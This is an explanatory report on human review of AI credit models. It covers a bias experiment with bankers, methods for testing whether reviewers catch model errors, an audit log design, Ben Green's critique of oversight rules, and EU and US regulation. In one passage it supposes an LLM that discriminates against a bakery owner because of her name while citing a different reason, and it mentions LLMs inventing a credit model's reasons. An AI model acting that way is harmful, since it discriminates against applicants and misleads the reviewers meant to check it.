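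Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality. About a third of the professionals worked unaided, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. Each applicant received an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic the model used, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers told the professionals who saw grades whether their model was designed to limit discrimination or might lead them to discriminate.

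Unaided bankers chose applicants who returned 109 points on average, no better than choosing at random. Bankers with the fair model averaged 107, and those with the generic model averaged 110. Always choosing the applicant the model graded higher would have returned about 115 with the fair model and 120 with the generic one. Those two figures are probably too high, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate test set.

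### What a 55% follow rate means

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels above the other's, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced 50%, which suggests that they put little trust in the model's grades.

If professionals followed the grades in some share f of their choices and chose at random in the rest, they would pick the better-graded applicant with probability f + (1 − f)/2. A probability of 55% would therefore mean that they followed the grades in about one choice in ten.

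Even this may overstate the influence of the models' advice, since professionals sometimes liked the same characteristics that the models graded highly, such as a high income, and would have agreed anyway. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, holding the applicants' characteristics constant. A better grade still made an applicant more likely to be chosen, so the advice had some effect of its own.

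Professionals followed the fair and generic models at about the same rate, although they knew which one they were using. They also rated the two as equally fair. This suggests that an on-screen warning about a biased model may have little effect. But the advice changed choices so little that the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference between the models.

### Following biased advice

Human review can fail to correct bias because the reviewer follows a biased recommendation. To detect this, Gaudeul and colleagues first measured how professionals chose on their own.

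Without AI, and taking 50% as the baseline, a woman had a 54.2% probability of being chosen over an otherwise identical man (coefficient +0.042), and an Italian had a 47.2% probability of being chosen over an otherwise identical German (−0.028). The difference for Italians could easily be due to chance, but professionals were significantly less likely to choose someone from the other country. Combining that effect with the coefficient for Italians gives an Italian applicant a probability of about 44% with a German professional and 51% with an Italian one.

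These figures combine bankers and personnel staff. Bankers on their own showed no detectable bias by gender or nationality, so the preference for women came mainly from the personnel staff. Gaudeul and colleagues also report the AI's effects for the two groups combined, so the results are weaker evidence about bankers than the number of participants suggests.

Professionals chose Italian applicants less often with the generic model. This included Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italian applicants when deciding alone.

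The accounts of gender are less consistent. The report's detailed analysis describes the generic model as reducing an existing bias against men, but its summary describes a new bias against women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, also describes a new bias against women. The reversal seems to have happened mainly among male professionals.

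A low follow rate doesn't protect applicants when the model's bias is strong and the reviewer's own is weak. As a rough illustration, if the generic model preferred the man in every otherwise identical pair, and its advice decided one choice in ten, a woman's chance would fall from 54.2% to 0.9 × 54.2 = 48.8%, reversing the reviewers' small bias toward women.

It is unclear whether people follow biased advice more readily when they share the bias. The 2024 paper concludes that they do. The 2025 report supports this conclusion in one passage, which reports that the pro-German model influenced Germans more than Italians, but contradicts it in another, which reports a larger change among Italians.

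### Overriding fair advice

Bias can also persist when reviewers depart from a fair recommendation to suit their own preferences. Before making any choices, the professionals rated how much each characteristic mattered to them and indicated which type of applicant they favoured. Only 17% rated gender as irrelevant, and only 10% rated nationality as irrelevant. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

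These preferences predicted the professionals' choices with the fair model, with the generic model and without AI. German professionals were as biased against Italians with the fair model as without it. The fair model did not grade nationality, so it rated applicants who differed only in nationality equally, and professionals could choose between them based on their own preferences.

The bias against men disappeared with the fair model, a larger change than the follow rate can explain. If the advice decided one choice in ten and favoured women half the time, a woman's chance of being chosen would fall only from 54.2% to about 53.8%. Seeing a table that showed gender as irrelevant may have influenced professionals directly, or the original bias of 4.2 points may have been partly random variation.

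Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair model could make a biased person's discrimination more precise. In lending terms, suppose a banker prefers men and will choose a woman only if she is at least two points more creditworthy. The woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6. Without a model, the banker misjudges their scores as 8 and 5 and lends to the woman. With an accurate model, the banker sees that she leads by only one point and lends to the man. They found no clear sign of this effect in the experiment, where preferences influenced decisions about as much with a model as without one.

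The 2024 paper concludes that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The bankers' results fit that conclusion, since the bankers did no better than chance on their own but still mostly ignored advice that would have earned them more. The generic model's effect on Italians shows that algorithm aversion and automation bias can occur together. In Jung's experiment in Egypt, too, officers who could question a chatbot followed its wrong approvals more often for men than for women.

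### How far the game resembles a loan review

The professionals had to choose one of two people to receive the money, whereas an underwriter normally judges one applicant and can refuse. The applicants in the game were also individuals rather than firms, and the professionals had six facts about each and no accounts to check. An underwriter with a full file has more legitimate reasons to prefer one applicant, which may leave less room for personal preference.

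The design may also have drawn unusual attention to gender and nationality. The researchers asked professionals to rate both characteristics, showed them a table of their own answers and then gave them pairs that mostly differed in one or the other. Lenders would be unlikely to prepare their underwriters this way, so the direction of the findings is more useful than their size.

Discrimination would probably be harder for a reviewer to see in a credit memo than in grades. The generic model lowered an applicant's grade for being a woman or an Italian, and a reviewer could see that it had. An LLM that charged the bakery's owner more because of her name would probably give another reason, such as the length of her credit history, so the reviewer would see nothing to object to.

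### What the professionals said about their employers

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants. Between four and nine worked in banking (two tables in the report give different counts). All 13 had volunteered, so their views may not be typical.

The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. The game contained such a conflict, because always following the generic model would have earned bankers about 5 points more per 100 lent than always following the fair one. Reviewers with this attitude are unlikely to object to a lender's policy or model that disadvantages one group if it appears profitable.

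They were most willing to use AI to analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge soft information such as an interview. They believed they could assess individual cases better than a model. That may be true when they meet the applicant, but using their own discretion also allows personal preferences to influence the decision.

Interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI's recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations provide such guidance, let reviewers justify their overrides, and monitor the results for bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of the study, adds that decision-makers should have data on their own performance and possible biases.

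Useful guidance for a small business lender would require underwriters to base overrides on evidence. An underwriter could override a bakery's refusal because bank statements show that its balance fell when it bought a mixer, but not because the owner seems reliable. This rule would limit how often reviewers replace fair recommendations with their own preferences. It would not stop them from accepting biased recommendations, because they don't have to give a reason for accepting one.

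Asking reviewers how they use the AI's advice won't reveal the problem either. In the experiment, professionals who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed its advice.

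## How a lender can test its human review

A lender has to measure its reviewers' work because their own accounts of how they use a model are unreliable. It can't tell from either the override rate or the default rate it already has whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes.

### Override rates and missing outcomes

A low override rate can mean that the model is rarely wrong or that reviewers rarely check it. Suppose two lenders each review 1,000 files and override 30. At the first, the model is wrong on 30 files. Its reviewers correct 24 of those errors and overturn 6 good recommendations. At the second, the model is wrong on 100 files. Its reviewers correct 3 errors and overturn 27 good recommendations, which they could expect from picking 30 files at random. Both lenders have an override rate of 3%, but the first ends up with 12 wrong decisions and the second with 124.

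The override rate equals e(1 − o) + (1 − e)u, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, o is the overreliance rate and u is the underreliance rate. The lender knows only the override rate, and many combinations of e, o and u produce the same rate. To separate them, it needs files with known right answers.

Repayment records supply some of those answers, but only for applicants who received a loan.

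| Model recommends | Reviewer decides | Does the lender learn whether the applicant would repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

A lender's default rate doesn't show whether its reviewers were right to refuse applicants, because it covers only the loans that were made. Suppose the model recommends approving 1,000 applicants and the reviewers refuse 100 of them. Of the 900 who get loans, 45 default, or 5%. Suppose also that a bad approval costs the lender five units and a wrong rejection costs one. If 40 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the refusals saved the lender 200 units and cost it 60. If only 5 would have defaulted, they saved 25 units and cost 95.

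Lenders can estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants with similar figures. But if reviewers refused people because of something worrying they heard in an interview, the approved applicants were safer, and the estimate will make sensible refusals look like mistakes.

A lender can test its human review more directly by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the reviewers would have refused. If 40 out of 100 defaulted, the test would cost 140 units, though the lender could make the loans small to reduce that. Rules such as the SBA's on cash flow would limit the test to borderline refusals, and the result would take months or years.

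### Files with planted errors

A lender can get a faster answer by planting errors. It takes past files with verified figures and alters the credit memo but not the source documents. In the bakery's file, the memo would omit the oven loan while the notes to the accounts still disclosed it. The lender then mixes the altered memos, along with some unaltered ones, into the reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are involved. Someone outside the team keeps the list of test files and makes sure that no altered memo leads to a real loan.

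A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the error. For example, a reviewer who rejects the bakery's application because its owner seems inexperienced has not found the oven loan.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, but with so few files, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for the true rate, is (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n). Here p is 0.8, n is 50 and z is 1.96, which gives a range of about 67% to 89%. With 200 catches out of 250, the range would narrow to about 75% to 84%.

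An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. The 50 errors might consist of 25 faulty sums, all of which reviewers caught, and 25 missing debts, of which they caught 15. Their catch rate for missing debts is then 60%, with an interval of about 41% to 77%. The formula also assumes that the files are independent. If five reviewers checked ten files each and one of them missed nearly everything, the team's overall catch rate is less certain than the interval suggests.

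The lender uses the unaltered files to measure false alarms. To learn whether the memo causes the misses, the lender also needs a comparison group that reviews the files without the memo, as in any test of automation bias.

Planted errors can't measure how reviewers handle mistakes the test's designers haven't thought of. After the oven loan, the designers will plant debts in the notes, and reviewers will learn to read them. But suppose a café has taken a merchant cash advance, in which a finance company pays a lump sum and collects a share of card sales until the café has repaid it. The card processor may deduct that share before the money reaches the café's account, so the bank statements show smaller deposits and no repayments. If nobody at the lender has come across this, the test won't include it, and a catch rate of 80% on planted errors is no evidence that reviewers would notice it.

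Planting errors too often may make the test overstate reviewers' everyday performance, because reviewers who find an error in every tenth file have more reason to stay alert than they do when real errors turn up once in 500. Planting fewer errors would make the test more realistic but slower. At one altered memo per 200 files, it takes 10,000 files to plant 50 errors.

### A second underwriter without the memo

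To find errors it didn't introduce deliberately, the lender can have a second underwriter assess a random sample of real files from scratch. The second underwriter gets the source documents but not the memo, the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because the model's advice and the earlier decision could each sway them. If the two underwriters disagree, a third person checks the source documents.

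The lender can also use this to estimate roughly how many errors both people missed. Suppose the first reviewers found 30 errors in the sampled memos and the second underwriters' figures revealed 25, of which 15 were the same. The second underwriters therefore found half of the first group's 30. If they also found half of all the errors, there were 50 in total (30 × 25 / 15). The two groups found 40 different errors between them, so both missed about 10. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

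The calculation assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. A debt in the notes is easy for anyone to miss, so the real number of undetected errors is probably higher.

Disagreement doesn't always mean the first reviewer was wrong. Unaided officers in Jung's experiment made the right decision on only about 55% of applications, so a second opinion may be no better than the first. The lender should also have pairs of underwriters assess some files without the model. If they disagree on 12% of those files, and a reviewer with the memo disagrees with an unaided underwriter on 13%, most of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. Disputes about figures are easier to settle because they have a factual answer, such as whether the bakery owes the oven manufacturer money.

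### Random checks of confident files

Tests of reviewers don't cover files that the model decides without referring them, so the lender has to draw a random sample of these files and have an underwriter assess them without seeing the model's decisions. Staff who choose files that look suspicious may find more errors, but the lender can't work out an error rate from that selection.

If the model is wrong on 1% of these files, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error. The lender would need to sample 299 files to raise that chance to 95%, or about 3,000 if the error occurs in one file in 1,000. Random checks therefore find common errors more reliably than rare ones. When a check finds a new problem, such as the café's cash advance, the lender can search its other files for the same problem instead of waiting for it to appear in another sample.

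The lender can sample a higher share of large loans than of small ones, as long as it weights the results to correct for the difference. If it samples 10% of small loans and 50% of large ones, each error found in the small-loan sample represents about ten errors among all small loans, and each error found in the large-loan sample represents about two among all large loans.

### Following up overrides

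The lender should record the direction of each override and the evidence for it. When a reviewer turns a refusal into an approval, repayment eventually gives some indication of whether the override was right. Suppose reviewers have approved 60 applicants against the model's recommendation and 54 of them repaid. That 90% repayment rate is above the 83% needed to break even at the five-to-one costs used earlier. But the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so the lender couldn't be confident that the overrides did better than break even. Results for a single reviewer would be even less certain.

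When a reviewer turns an approval into a refusal, the lender can check whether the reason was correct. For example, if the reviewer refused a bakery because its $2,500 monthly payments looked like an undisclosed loan, a colleague can find out whether the payments were rent. This check doesn't show whether the bakery would have repaid.

A lender that followed up only overrides would miss overreliance, so it also needs to follow up a random sample of accepted recommendations. It should also review its incentives for officers, since those at the lender Chen and colleagues studied contributed less when they were behind on approvals that counted towards their bonuses.

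### What a decision log records

All of these tests depend on accurate records of what the model recommended and what the reviewer decided. Sachan and colleagues designed a log that would make any later change to those records detectable.

1. For each application, the system creates a file with the prompt, the model's response and its name, the explanation of its decision, the expert's identity and final decision, and the network address of the workplace computer.
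2. It stores the full file in the lender's cloud storage and an anonymised copy on IPFS, a network that spreads files over many computers.
3. It calculates a hash of each version. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character, such as a digit in the coverage ratio, produces a completely different code.
4. It writes the hashes to a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards. The files themselves stay off the blockchain, because data protection law restricts the permanent storage of personal information.
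5. An auditor later recalculates the hashes and compares them with the originals.

The log also records model updates, so a lender that finds a fault in one version could trace the decisions that version influenced.

To test the audit, the researchers randomly altered between 2% and 18% of the stored files. The audit took longer when they altered more files, on both the public and the private blockchain they tried. The test covered record-keeping and involved no reviewers' judgments or live loans.

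The rule as printed flags tampering only if both the cloud file and the IPFS copy fail to match their original hashes, so someone could alter the cloud file alone without being detected. The intended rule is probably that either mismatch counts as tampering.

Even with that corrected, matching hashes show only that a record hasn't changed since the system created it, not that the record was accurate or the review careful. A reviewer who approved the bakery after ten seconds, without opening the notes, would leave a log with matching hashes, and so would a reviewer who spent an hour on the file and missed the oven loan.

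A lender could also log the reviewer's own reasons, any decision the reviewer made before seeing the advice, and the documents the reviewer opened. These fields are not on the researchers' list, but they would help the lender investigate a missed error, though opening a document is weak evidence of reading it.

Sachan and colleagues want the log to protect experts from unfair blame as well as to trace responsibility. But the log could also expose experts to unfair blame, because the record of a bad approval shows who accepted the recommendation. A lender could blame that person for an error even when its own tests would have shown that most reviewers miss it.

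### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) considers this shifting of blame part of a wider problem. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require a person to make the final decision or call for "meaningful" human review.

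He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies allow an agency to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. If the oversight doesn't work, the condition offers little protection but still makes the algorithm look acceptable. The agency and the vendor get to use a faulty system, and the front-line employee takes the blame when it fails.

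Green would place the burden of proof on agencies that want to use algorithms for important decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. He thinks an agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, even with a person in charge. The agency would publish its justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green doesn't propose a general ban, but he also doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide alone.

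Green writes about government, where a decision can take away someone's liberty or benefits, but he notes that much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. The first part of his proposal transfers easily to lending, where a bank would have to run tests like those above before it counted its reviewers as a safeguard. The second part is harder to transfer because the public has no vote on a bank's software. The nearest equivalent would be approval by the bank's board or its regulator.

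The best reply to Green is that imperfect oversight may still be better than the alternatives, and his burden of proof could favour the status quo, since lenders have never had to prove that unaided underwriters are accurate. In Jung's experiment, officers rejected much of the good advice, yet having it still made them more accurate. Blocking the system because its reviewers performed poorly would have left them less accurate. Wang and colleagues' field experiment with a predictive model also showed that reviewers don't always fail.

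This reply is a good reason to hold the existing process to the same standard as the new one. A lender could compare unaided underwriters, the model alone, and reviewers with the model on the same files, and choose whichever makes the fewest costly mistakes. But the reply doesn't justify a rule that only requires a person to be present. The officers in Jung's experiment would have satisfied that rule even if the advice had been much worse.

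### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

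The high-risk category for credit covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. An LLM that assesses a sole trader probably falls within the category, because a sole trader is a natural person and the wording makes no exception for business loans. An assessment of a limited company falls outside it, but if the system also evaluates the company's owner as a guarantor, that part of the assessment may be covered. Courts or regulators could draw these lines differently.

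The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

US law gives business applicants a right to the reasons for a credit refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify a business with annual revenue of $1 million or less of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Larger businesses must be notified within a reasonable time and can request written reasons. The reasons must be specific and describe the actual basis for the decision. An LLM that guesses at a credit model's reasons, as the LLMs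 in Geng and colleagues' test did, could therefore put a lender in breach even if the refusal was sound.

US guidance on model risk is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and subjecting the model to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts independent and influential enough to get it changed. An underwriter who can only accept or reject individual files doesn't have that influence. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

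The guidance also excludes generative AI and simple spreadsheet arithmetic. If a bank uses a predictive credit model, a spreadsheet for the coverage ratio and an LLM for the memo, the guidance covers only the credit model. Banks choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope through their own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

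In November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) covers credit decisions, among other uses, and suggests stronger controls and more direct human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples put AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest of four risk tiers and real-time credit decisions in the highest.

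The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no new requirements for banks. But the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reports that the framework covers whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe advises banks that naming a reviewer may not be enough for meaningful oversight. A bank that has measured its reviewers' catch rate would have much better evidence to give an examiner than one that can show only that a person signed every file.
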